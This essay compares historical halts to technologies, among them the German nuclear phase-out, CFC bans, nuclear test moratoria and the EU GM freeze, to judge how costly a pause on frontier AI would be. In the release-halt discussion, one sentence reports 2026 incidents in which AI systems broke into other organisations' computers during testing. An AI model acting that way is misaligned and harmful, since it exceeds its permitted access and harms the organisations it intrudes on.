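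On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Three days later Angela Merkel's government in Germany ordered eight reactors shut for three months. About 250,000 people marched against nuclear power in the following weeks, and the Greens threatened her party in state elections. That summer parliament closed those eight permanently and required the rest to close by 2022. The last reactors shut in April 2023.

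Matthes (2010), in *Erste Auswertung des am 5. September 2010 ausgehandelten Modells für die Laufzeitverlängerung*, an analysis for the environmental group WWF, estimated that the extension would bring the reactors' owners extra profits of €58 billion in 2010 prices if electricity prices held steady and €94 billion if they rose moderately. The state planned to take about €27 billion of this through a fuel tax and payments into a fund for energy saving and climate protection. That left the companies between €31 billion and €68 billion, before the cost of safety upgrades. The government's direct loss from reversing the extension was therefore at most €27 billion, most of it spread over more than two decades.

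Ministers also heard warnings about the wider economy. In June 2011, Bardt's *Economic Consequences of an Accelerated Phase-out of Nuclear Power Plants in Germany* estimated that the shutdown would raise electricity production costs by €55 billion. Matthes (2012), in *Exit economics*, argued that the effects would be small. He expected electricity prices to rise by at most €5 per megawatt-hour for a few years around 2020, and national output to be lower by perhaps 0.3 per cent at the worst point, shortly before 2030. Parliament had only restored the 2002 timetable, slightly accelerated, and companies and markets had prepared for it. According to the Federal Environment Agency, the country also had about 10 gigawatts of surplus generating capacity, enough to cover the eight reactors' 8.4 gigawatts.

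The largest losses fell on people who neither owned reactors nor sat in the government. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used data on German power stations from 2010 to 2017 to train a program to predict how each station would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal-fired stations replaced most of the lost electricity, and imports and gas replaced much of the rest. They estimate that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and that these deaths made up over 70 per cent of a total cost to society of $12 billion a year, against a benefit of about $0.2 billion from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste.

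The total depends heavily on the value that economists put on a life, and falls to $6.4 billion if that value is $3 million instead of $7.9 million. The version later published in a journal, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis et al., 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The campaign group WePlanet estimates 19,200 premature deaths in all, but it assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity, whereas Jarvis and colleagues estimate that imports alone replaced about a fifth.

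Even the lower end of the published range is more than three times the highest estimate of what farmers across the whole EU gave up by not growing GM crops. But the German case is a weaker counterexample than this comparison suggests. Premise 3 is about losses that the decision-maker expected, and few voters connected deaths from lung disease with closed reactors. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out.

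The operators opposed the phase-out openly, though perhaps less fiercely than their losses would suggest. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the nuclear plants' operating profit fell by $1.6 billion a year, or 35 per cent. But the fuel tax would have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer, and their four owners also had coal and gas stations, which earned more once the reactors had closed.

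The companies also went to court. They claimed €875 million for the three-month standstill, and the Swedish state company Vattenfall sought a further €4.7 billion from an international tribunal, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out*. DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute* reports that the companies put their total damages at about €19 billion. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the state had restricted the companies' property rights without expropriating them, and that they deserved some compensation.

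In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.43 billion. Nearly all of it was for electricity that the companies could no longer generate, at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, according to the environment ministry's summary of the deal, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. Only €142.5 million was for investments the companies had made because they trusted the extension. Because the companies could not have refused the halt, the €2.43 billion shows what it cost the treasury ten years later but is a poor measure of what it cost them. The companies also recovered nearly €6.3 billion in fuel tax, which the state had to repay after the Constitutional Court struck down the tax in 2017, Energia.gr reported.

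Harrison guesses that protest raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. That seems low if one counts the decades of campaigning that had given Germans an anti-nuclear party to vote for. France kept its reactors after Fukushima. Fear of an accident also explains much of Germany's decision. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that the phase-out's benefits would have matched its costs only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of a disaster on the scale of Fukushima within 21 years. With the lower published cost estimates, the required chance falls to between one in ten and one in four, still far above any serious estimate of the danger. But ministers and voters perceived a large danger after Fukushima, which raised R, the value placed on averting the harm.

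### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chemical companies sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. American environmental groups publicised the hypothesis, and Harrison credits them with helping bring about the first American bans in 1977. Those bans covered most spray cans, for which manufacturers already had other propellants and simple pumps, but did not cover refrigerators.

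A few large firms such as DuPont dominated CFC production, and the industry at first opposed regulation. Its expected losses fell as substitutes began to look feasible. By the mid-1980s DuPont had realised that a worldwide limit would create a market for replacement chemicals, which it was well placed to make and which could earn it more than CFCs did. A ban in the United States alone would have shifted sales to foreign producers. DuPont then supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

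In Britain the aerosol industry also dropped its opposition, after Friends of the Earth had urged shoppers to boycott products containing CFCs. Governments then found it easier to tighten the treaty in 1990. Harrison says he cannot tell whether the boycott or the prospect of new profits led the companies to change their position. He estimates the effect of protest at 5 to 25 percentage points for the bans of the 1970s and at 1 to 10 points for the stricter treaty.

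The halt was cheap for the American government. According to figures that Harrison cites, the United States would have gained roughly $3.5 trillion from carrying out the Montreal Protocol on its own, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The halt would have been worthwhile even at many times that cost. The case shows that low cost and campaigning can occur together, but it does not show that the campaign needed the low cost.

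### The American supersonic airliner

The Boeing 2707 was a planned supersonic airliner. The federal government paid over $1 billion towards it before the Senate cut off the money in 1971. More than 30 environmental, labour and consumer groups had lobbied Congress to end the programme, but Harrison, who mentions the case only in a footnote, suspects that technical problems and fast-rising costs mattered more.

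The money already spent on the American supersonic airliner was gone whether or not Congress stopped the project in 1971, so it was not part of the cost of restraint. Congress gave up the hope of a working aircraft, which was worth less each time the estimated price rose. Boeing and its workers around Seattle had more to lose. Britain and France were already flying Concorde prototypes, and the Soviet Union had built its own supersonic airliner, so senators accepted the risk that foreign manufacturers would capture the market. That market turned out to be very small, but senators could not be sure of that at the time.

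The case fits premise 3, since the Senate gave up fairly little by stopping. But it is weak evidence for the premise, because the bills might have ended the programme even without protest.

### The Harvard balloon experiment

Some scientists propose to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight. From 2017, researchers at Harvard University planned a small outdoor test called SCoPEx, with money from several billionaires and private foundations. In 2021 they intended to fly the equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, wrote an open letter demanding that Harvard cancel the project. They warned of "risks of catastrophic consequences" if anyone ever used the technology at scale. Newspapers often presented the dispute as Indigenous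 people against a rich university and Bill Gates. About a month after the letter, Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place.

Harrison thinks public pressure was probably the main reason, because the decision followed the letter so closely. He estimates its influence at 30 to 60 percentage points, the highest of these four cases. The committee gave up very little, since no company had sales to protect, no government had asked for the results, and the researchers could go on with laboratory work. But supporters of the technology believe it could save the world trillions of dollars a year in damage from climate change. If they are right, the halt may have been expensive for everybody else.

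An earlier British project, SPICE, shows how easily a campaign can get too much credit. Its organisers postponed a balloon test on 26 September 2011, and later that day the campaign organisation ETC Group published an open letter against it. They cancelled the test the following April, but the project's chief scientist attributed this to a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent on a similar balloon. Universities have since avoided large outdoor tests, but people with less to fear from bad publicity have still run outdoor tests. They include an American start-up that released a few grams of sulphur from balloons over Mexico and a British researcher whose hardware cost under $1,000.

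### Sorting the cases

In this table a campaign counts as strong if it put heavy pressure on the people who decided.

| | Strong campaign | Weak campaign |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | German nuclear power | None of the four |
| Low cost | SCoPEx | American CFC bans of the 1970s; supersonic airliner |

Several of these entries are debatable. One open letter is a modest campaign by most standards, and it was strong only relative to a university committee with no reason to resist. Anyone who considers 30 organisations lobbying Congress a lot of pressure would move the airliner to the left. The CFC entry would also move left if it covered the British boycott of the 1980s, and it would move up if it used the cost that producers feared in 1974.

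Germany is the most important entry because it falls in the only cell that premise 3 rules out. Its cost could be called low because Merkel's government passed most of the loss to the operators and to people breathing dirtier air, and because the decision was popular. But ministers abandoned their own policy within months of adopting it, gave up billions in expected payments, and exposed the state to lawsuits. A respected institute had also just told them that electricity would cost €55 billion more to produce. No minister who blocked GM crops in 1999 faced anything comparable.

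Those who use premise 3 against a pause in AI have to choose which losses to count. Samin and others point to the huge sums that companies and investors have at stake. If such losses make a halt costly, the German halt was costly too, and premise 3 is false. If only the government's own losses count, the German halt may fit the premise, but then the money invested in AI counts only to the extent that losing it would hurt the politicians who decide.

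### Does the claim survive where there is a military rival?

A defender of premise 3 can accept the German case and narrow the premise to the claim that a campaign can win an expensive halt, but not where a military rival would gain a dangerous lead by carrying on. Germany fits this claim because L, the loss to rivals who continue, was close to zero. It lost no security by closing reactors while France kept its own running, and it could buy electricity from its neighbours.

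Energy did turn out to have some strategic weight. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy prices rose and Belgium postponed its nuclear phase-out. Germany still closed its last reactors, only a few months late. The concern was expense and dependence on foreign fuel, not that another country would use an extra reactor against Germany.

The narrower claim excludes the case that refutes the broader one, so it needs to be tested on other cases, and Harrison provides two. In 1989 a movement in Soviet Kazakhstan, led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, protested against nuclear explosions at the Semipalatinsk site, the largest in the Soviet Union. It forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the site closed two years later. The United States was still testing, so the campaign won a halt in weapons work from a superpower that could not count on its rival to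 do the same.

The defender's best reply is that the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping its nuclear tests, because by then it had thousands of warheads, was already winding down the arms race and was losing its hold on its republics. This is plausible, but it needs support from Soviet estimates made at the time, like those in the American documents for 1958. Otherwise the defender is inferring the low cost from the fact that Moscow stopped.

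Sweden is weaker evidence. It could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and formally gave up the attempt in 1968, after public opinion and much of the governing Social Democratic party had turned against the bomb. But leaders also thought that a small arsenal would deter little and might draw Sweden into a war, and they wanted to spend the money on the welfare state. Harrison credits the protesters with only 1 to 15 percentage points.

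The narrower claim therefore has no clear counterexample, but it also has little support, because hardly any campaign on record has demanded that a state give up a weapon it badly wanted while a rival kept building it.

### Technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of new technologies, has collected examples of technologies that governments and companies could have pursued but did not. His list includes nuclear-powered aircraft, Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, and a Soviet computer network that officials abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped radiological weapons meant to spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb.

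Military rivalry does not make restraint impossible. But few of these cases are directly relevant to premise 3, because public campaigns played a part in only some of them. Maas finds mixed motives for restraint, including expense, quarrels between departments, treaty obligations and, in a few cases, public pressure. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

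Readers of Maas's essay raised two objections. Many of his examples concern one or two countries, so the technology may have advanced elsewhere. It is also hard to tell whether a technology was restrained or just lacked merit. Maas includes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century, which he attributes partly to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine. A reader replied that batteries were too weak, which would mean the decline was not a case of restraint.

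Maas points out that the opposite mistake is also common. When a government drops a promising technology, later writers tend to assume it would never have worked, because they have no finished product to judge it by. This affects premise 3, since a halt that made a government give up something valuable comes to look cheap once everyone has forgotten what the technology might have done. Failed halts, meanwhile, leave the weapon or product behind as a reminder. Historians who rely on hindsight will therefore overcount cheap halts.

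Harrison's cases have a different bias. He looked for technologies that somebody had restrained and that had drawn protests, so campaigns that achieved nothing are mostly missing. His sample can provide a counterexample to premise 3, but it can't show how often campaigners lose when a halt is costly. Larger samples exist mainly for low-stakes cases. He cites researchers who found 61 automated systems, for tasks such as detecting fraud, that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, often after protests. An agency that dropped one of these lost some efficiency and little else.

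The test halt and the GM freeze bring the comparison to six cases, and recoding one of them can change the verdict on premise 3. The premise survives only if the German phase-out is coded as cheap for its government. A better sample would start from the demands campaigners made, including those that failed.

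## How campaigns and bargains changed the cost

Under Premises 1 and 2, stopping cost Washington and the European governments little, so it isn't obvious why they needed a public campaign to make them stop, or what the campaign won. One answer is that the cost was low partly because campaigners, or the officials who negotiated the halt, had lowered it. In that case, a campaign can help lower the cost of restraint, and a demand that looks costly at the start may become less costly later.

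### Why a cheap halt needed a push

A government stops only if continuing is worse for it than restraint, so it may continue with an almost worthless technology as long as nobody objects. Campaigners can convince ministers that the technology is dangerous, which raises R, or make it politically damaging to continue, which raises K. If the government is internally divided, they can also strengthen one side.

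Eisenhower was already inclined toward a test moratorium in May 1954, three years before SANE existed, when he told the National Security Council that accepting one would put the Russians on the spot. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he said. But Strauss and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to oppose the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The matter stalled for almost four years.

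Protest strengthened Dulles's side of this quarrel. In April 1958, in a record that Burr and Montford quote, he asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". In August Strauss complained to Eisenhower that the decision to stop was a triumph for the Russians. Eisenhower answered that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Eisenhower had wanted to stop for years, and anger abroad gave Dulles an argument strong enough to set against those of the laboratories. American campaigners deserve only part of the credit, since Dulles worried mainly about foreign governments and Moscow had just announced its own halt.

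European campaigners did more to supply the reason for stopping. In the mid-1990s Danish environmental groups persuaded their parliament to ask how weedkiller-tolerant crops would affect weedkiller use in the long run. The environment ministry made the question part of its risk assessment, and Denmark then objected to every such crop that a company proposed to sell across the EU (Levidow 2009, *Making Europe unsafe for agbiotech*). In Italy, environmental groups and food retailers allied with the Coltivatori Diretti, a union of about a million mostly small farmers.

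French farmers were split over insect-resistant maize. The largest union wanted it, while the smaller, left-wing Confédération Paysanne attacked it as a threat to farmers' independence. A minister who refused approvals would therefore anger some farmers and please others. To that extent, the campaign lowered the political cost of restraint as well as raising the cost of continuing.

### Who took GM food off the shelves, and when

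Campaigners also put pressure on shops, which could act without a vote in the Council of Ministers. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that its own-label food would be free of GM ingredients by 1 May. The executive responsible describes this as "very much my personal decision" in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding"*.

The larger British chains waited a year, then acted within six weeks of one another. Marks & Spencer announced a ban on GM ingredients on 16 March 1999 and Sainsbury's did so the next day, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999). Sainsbury's had also formed a group to find non-GM supplies with Marks & Spencer, Carrefour in France, Delhaize in Belgium, Migros in Switzerland and Esselunga in Italy. The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* reported that only Tesco, the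 biggest chain, had no plans to phase out GM ingredients. By 28 April, Tesco and the food manufacturer Unilever had joined the ban, according to Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999). Nestlé and Cadbury followed within two days, and in early May it emerged that Northern Foods, which supplied all the major supermarkets, had quietly done the same.

Supermarkets took longer to remove GM ingredients than to announce the removal. Sainsbury's finished on 19 July, according to the company's own record, *Sainsbury's completes GM elimination* (Sainsbury Archive, 1999). Marks & Spencer changed its last 21 products in October, and some chains were still working through theirs in December, according to *Supermarkets raise resistance to GMproduce* (Houchin, 1999). Dutch chains asked suppliers for labels in mid-1999, but most suppliers changed their recipes instead. Spanish retailers had adopted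 a non-GM policy by early 2000.

The shops gave up very little. The Independent reported that more than 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products, less than 1 per cent, contained modified soya or maize. A Tesco director, John Longworth, said in Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* that customers saw "no new benefits" in the products. One in four of those surveyed wanted them removed. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when pressed it gave a rather small percentage, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Even fewer wanted GM food. Campaigners therefore needed only a determined minority, because almost nobody opposed them.

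Lower prices might have given some shoppers a reason to defend GM food. One GM tomato purée had sold for about 18 per cent less than the ordinary kind, but the shop dropped it when stocks ran out. Levidow and Bijman (2002) found in *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry* that most retailers charged no more for non-GM food, so shoppers did not notice any cost. Marks & Spencer put the extra cost of meat from animals raised on non-GM feed at up to 8 per cent and did not know whether customers would pay it, and several other chains held back. Campaigners won quickly where the change was nearly free and slowly on animal feed, so Premise 3 fits the shops at least as well as it fits the ministers.

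### What the boycott did for ministers

By May 1999, German retailers had said they would not buy GM maize from French farmers. Levidow reports that few French farmers sowed the insect-resistant maize they were already allowed to grow, because they were unsure they could sell it. So a minister who refused to approve more varieties was withholding something most farmers could not profitably use.

The boycott lowered F, the gain forgone. It also lowered L, the loss to rivals, because foreign growers could not sell to the same shops. In the invented example, a unilateral halt cost 70, which is the gain of 100, minus the 60 preserved by substitutes, plus the 30 lost to rivals. If shops refused enough of the product to halve all three amounts, the halt would cost 35. Continuing costs 50, so the government would stop even though its rivals carried on and the pressure on the government itself had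 not grown.

Spain shows how much buyers mattered. Most Spanish GM maize went into animal feed, where it was mixed with ordinary maize and sold at the same price, and Spain was short of feed after American imports fell. Farmers there sowed insect-resistant varieties on roughly a tenth of their maize fields. Hardly any farmers elsewhere in the EU grew these varieties, although the same approval covered them.

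However, the supermarkets did not start the freeze. France announced in November 1998 that it would not approve a GM oilseed rape, four months before Marks & Spencer acted, and the EU's last approvals before the freeze also date from 1998. The boycott was strongest in Britain, but the British government was not among the five that declared in June 1999 that they would block approvals. Of those five countries, France and Italy had chains in the retailers' buying group, but Levidow and Bijman list no members from Denmark, Greece or Luxembourg.

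The claim that the boycott affected the declaration and the length of the freeze is easier to defend. Ministers called in June for stricter rules "to restore public and market confidence", so they were already treating the loss of buyers as a fact. By the autumn, investors were doing the same. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* quotes analysts who predicted that the industry's GM products would be seen as a "pariah", and reports that Monsanto's chief apologised to Greenpeace for his "enthusiasm". Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* reports that some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions in the late 1990s. As these firms withdrew, ministers had less to fear from them.

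Campaigners could not have done this in every industry, because the method depends on finding a powerful buyer who can do without the product. In *Fighting "Frankenfoods"*, Schurman identifies the structure of the food industry as a primary reason for the movement's success. Supermarkets sold food under their own names, so a scare about an ingredient hurt them directly, and a handful of chains could change what the whole supply chain produced. The Sentience Institute similarly concludes from the case that advocacy affects the adoption of a technology more readily when buyers can press sellers than when sellers press buyers.

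### Time limits and reciprocity

Eisenhower's August 1958 offer to suspend nuclear testing lowered the cost because the suspension would last only one year and depended on Soviet restraint. He told the public that a suspension was "not, in itself, a measure of disarmament or a limitation of armament". He presented it as a way to help the treaty talks, and he could end it without repudiating a policy.

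Each side loses less by halting when its rival halts too, even though there is then twice as much restraint. Washington and Moscow also had a common interest in keeping other countries from acquiring the bomb. In March 1958, Farley and two State Department colleagues thought the Soviets probably saw a test ban as a "relatively cheap way" of inhibiting new nuclear powers. Western campaigners could not make Moscow stop, but their protests probably made a halt more worthwhile for Khrushchev, whose announcement could embarrass Washington only because so many people already objected to the tests.

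A time limit, by contrast, can reduce how much a halt prevents. Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric explosions by the three nuclear powers from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year. The three powers then stopped testing for nearly three years, but in 1961 and 1962 the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons, an average of more than 50 a year over the four years from 1959 to 1962. The first count leaves out underground explosions, but the halt plainly delayed tests more than it prevented them. The Berlin crisis of 1961 might have led to a burst of testing even without the halt.

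Britain stayed out of the blocking group, but in 1998 its environment ministry announced a three-year moratorium on the commercial use of GM crops that tolerate weedkillers. Researchers would use the time to compare wildlife in fields of GM and ordinary crops. In February 1999 a coalition that soon had more than forty member organisations demanded a five-year freeze on the commercial use, import and patenting of GM products. The government could accept the shorter halt without conceding that the crops were harmful, and the experiments gave it a reason to wait for results.

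### The underground exemption and its price

American officials had considered banning only tests above ground long before the 1963 treaty. In January 1959 McCone proposed letting underground tests continue until experts had settled how to detect them. Dulles thought this politically impossible, because the Soviets could then break off the talks and leave the United States with the blame. That April, Eisenhower nevertheless offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, when it was clear that the three governments would not agree on inspections.

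The exemption helped persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support the treaty. In April 1963 they still said the United States needed "an energetic test program in all environments" to keep its superiority. In June, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), they found a complete ban incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for on-site inspection. By August they supported the treaty.

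The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained their reasons in *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They would accept a treaty only if the United States could withdraw easily. The treaty also had to leave the Soviet Union with no significant lead that the United States could not overcome, and successful cheating could not seriously upset the military balance, unless other advantages made up for a shortfall on either point.

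It did fall short by their own account. They thought the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that the treaty would make this lead permanent, while Soviet designers could probably catch up in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. But they had never thought the largest weapons important, and they judged the United States clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. They also hoped the treaty would widen the split between Moscow and Beijing, a gain they said would outweigh the technical losses.

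They then named four safeguards that would reduce the remaining risk:

- a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the means to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly
- better methods of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

The Joint Chiefs could insist on safeguards because, in Burr and Montford's judgement, their opposition in the Senate hearings would have doomed the treaty. Kennedy accepted the safeguards publicly in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test* (1963), giving "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that the government would pursue underground testing vigorously and pay for it. Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, credits these assurances with winning over the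 Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and with him the Senate, which approved the treaty 80 to 19.

The government intended to keep its promises. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the chairman of the Senate's armed services committee in a secret annex that officials were preparing extra underground tests, including larger and more elaborate ones (Gilpatric, in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*). According to a note to the published text, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wanted to leave the definition of an underground test vague because nobody knew what tests the country would need in ten years. He told colleagues that the success of treaties depended on "artful interpretation".

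The exemption raised S, the part of the gain that survives a halt. The safeguards were more like compensation, because the government promised the weapons establishment money and a long programme of work in exchange for its consent. Both made the treaty easier to accept and committed the country to developing more weapons.

### Whether a cheap halt restrains anything

A defender of premise 3 can reply that in all such bargains, negotiators lower the cost of a halt by exempting whatever the decision-maker values. On this view, campaigners get a low-cost halt that changes little, and a costly one remains out of reach.

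Testing after 1963 supports this. By the usual published counts, the United States exploded roughly 700 more nuclear devices before its last test in 1992, and the Soviet Union roughly 500 before it stopped in 1990. The American rate rose from about 24 tests a year between 1951 and 1958 to about 45 a year between 1964 and 1970, though the underground explosions were generally smaller. In 1971 a Pentagon official, Carl Walske, said that without the tests since 1963 the newest American missiles might have been only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets. Burr and Montford write that the treaty aided the arms race by making underground tests routine.

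The treaty did much more to reduce fallout. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, but on a far smaller scale. Burr and Montford cite a study by American health agencies, which tentatively found that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that worried parents about strontium-90 in milk, while the military gave up little. SANE also wanted a first step toward disarmament, and the treaty did little to achieve that.

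The exemption could separate the harm from the benefit because underground tests released little into the air and still taught designers most of what they wanted to learn, though at a higher cost. No similar exemption could have met the concerns of a campaign against the arms race, because the knowledge gained from testing was itself the harm. The reply on behalf of premise 3 is strongest in cases like this, where the harm and the benefit can't be separated. A narrow halt in AI raises the same question of whether anyone can separate the dangerous work from the valuable work.

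The European GM freeze fits the reply less well. By the late 2010s, long after the freeze had ended, GM planting in the EU was still tiny, having risen from a little over 30,000 hectares in 1999 to about 100,000 a year. If we measure how much a halt held back by what changes when a government lifts it, the freeze on approvals held back little.

The freeze ended under conditions that campaigners had helped to create. The shops' boycott lasted at least a decade, and the labelling rules that ended the freeze helped shops to keep GM ingredients out. Levidow and Toke (2008), in *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation*, attribute the blockage of GM crops to both regulatory disputes and the retailers' boycott. Spanish planting gives a rough idea of how much GM maize farmers elsewhere might have sown if they had found willing buyers, although the pest it resists is a bigger problem in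 some regions than others. The campaign as a whole therefore achieved more restraint than the formal halt did by removing demand for the product, with the large exception of imported feed.

This weakens premise 3 as a forecast, because the cost of a halt can change between campaigners' first demand and a government's decision. It does not refute the premise, since in both halts the cost had fallen or was already low when the government decided. The example of the shops also does not show that a campaign can make an expensive halt cheap, because European farmers had planted little GM seed to begin with.

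Bargains can also make the next halt harder to achieve. The safeguards conceded in 1963 helped to win one test ban treaty but later became an argument against a deeper one. In 1977, when President Jimmy Carter's government was considering a complete test ban, the Joint Chiefs repeated that they needed an aggressive underground programme "in keeping with the safeguards", according to Department of Defense records.

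In 1992, after the Cold War had ended, Congress stopped the underground tests, again with a time limit. The moratorium was to last only nine months, but the United States had still not tested a weapon when Medalia wrote in 2009. This was close to what the Joint Chiefs had predicted in 1958, when they warned that any suspension would become permanent.

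## What a halt to frontier AI would cost companies and economies

The commercial half of premise 4 is that companies and economies would lose a great deal if work on frontier AI stopped. How much they would lose depends on what stops, so the size of the industry, which people usually cite as support, is not enough to show this. In 1999, for example, European governments gave up little partly because they blocked only new GM approvals and kept importing feed.

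### Three kinds of AI halt

The word "pause" can mean at least three policies. A training halt bars companies from building models above a set level of capability. A release halt lets them build such models but not sell them. A service halt shuts down all AI services, including those already on the market.

Under a training halt, companies could still sell every model they have. Harrison made this point in 2023, when he doubted that a pause would demand much sacrifice from consumers. The companies would lose the sales of better models and the use of those models as research tools. According to Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in November 2026 that Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code its staff added in September, and that each version helps to build the next. If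 that is right, F, the gain forgone, grows faster during an AI training halt than it did during the nuclear one.

A release halt would leave companies free to use new models in their own research, but they would pay for training without any sales to cover it. It would also prevent less harm. A ban on sales would not have stopped the best-known incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers while developers were still testing the systems.

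A halt to AI services would end almost all of their current revenue and use. Anthropic alone had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These customers would have to go back to older software or hire more people.

| | Training halt | Release halt | Service halt |
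|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Building models above a set capability | Selling new models | All AI services |
| What a company keeps | Sales of existing models | Sales of existing models, and its own use of new ones | Its staff, chips and research |
| What it loses | Sales of future models, and faster research | Sales of future models, while it still pays to train them | All its AI revenue |

The ceiling a training halt sets on model power matters as much as the kind of halt. In 2023 PauseAI wanted a moratorium on models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. At the time, such a rule would have left every product on sale. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue now comes from models six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar 2026). Applying the 2023 ceiling to models already in use would therefore come close to a service halt,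 while a ceiling at today's level would spare those models. A fixed ceiling costs companies more the longer campaigners take to win it.

### Investment, revenue and lobbying

In January 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres and chips. By July they had raised the plan to between $720 billion and $745 billion, and in October the range was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Bank of America estimates the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027.

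Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, 2026) and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). The 2026 figure comes from the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Part-year accounts like these are normally unaudited. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue, a projection of current sales over a full year, at nearly $70 billion.

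Global GM seed sales came to a little over $2 billion in 1999. In the third quarter of 2026, the four technology companies spent about that much every day, or every two days after adjusting for inflation. By Harrison's figures, Monsanto was worth a little over $25 billion in the late 1990s and Anthropic about $5 billion in 2023. Investors valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

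In 2023 Harrison judged that AI companies lobbied no more heavily than biotechnology companies had, based partly on more than $140 million of biotech lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, or about $23 million a year. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a single network of political funds, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Election spending and lobbying are not strictly comparable, but Harrison's judgement no longer holds, and he had warned that it might soon go out of date. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to a group that supports regulating AI.

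A public campaign can defeat a large industry. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer that slavery was "extremely costly" to abolish and that campaigners won anyway. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation in the 1830s, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending. Slavery was not a technology, but its abolition is evidence against a general rule that campaigns win only cheap concessions. Abolition also took much longer than Miller's members want to wait for a halt to AI. Campaigners formed their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three more decades.

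### How long a company could stand still

A halt would cost companies the profit they expected from their AI spending, and nobody knows how large that profit would be. Investment figures do not measure this loss, because money already spent is gone either way, as with the American supersonic airliner, and a halt would save money that is planned but not yet committed. Investors have begun to doubt the expected profit. The combined market value of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell by almost $900 billion after they published their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had spent $45.2 billion more cash in the quarter than their businesses brought in.

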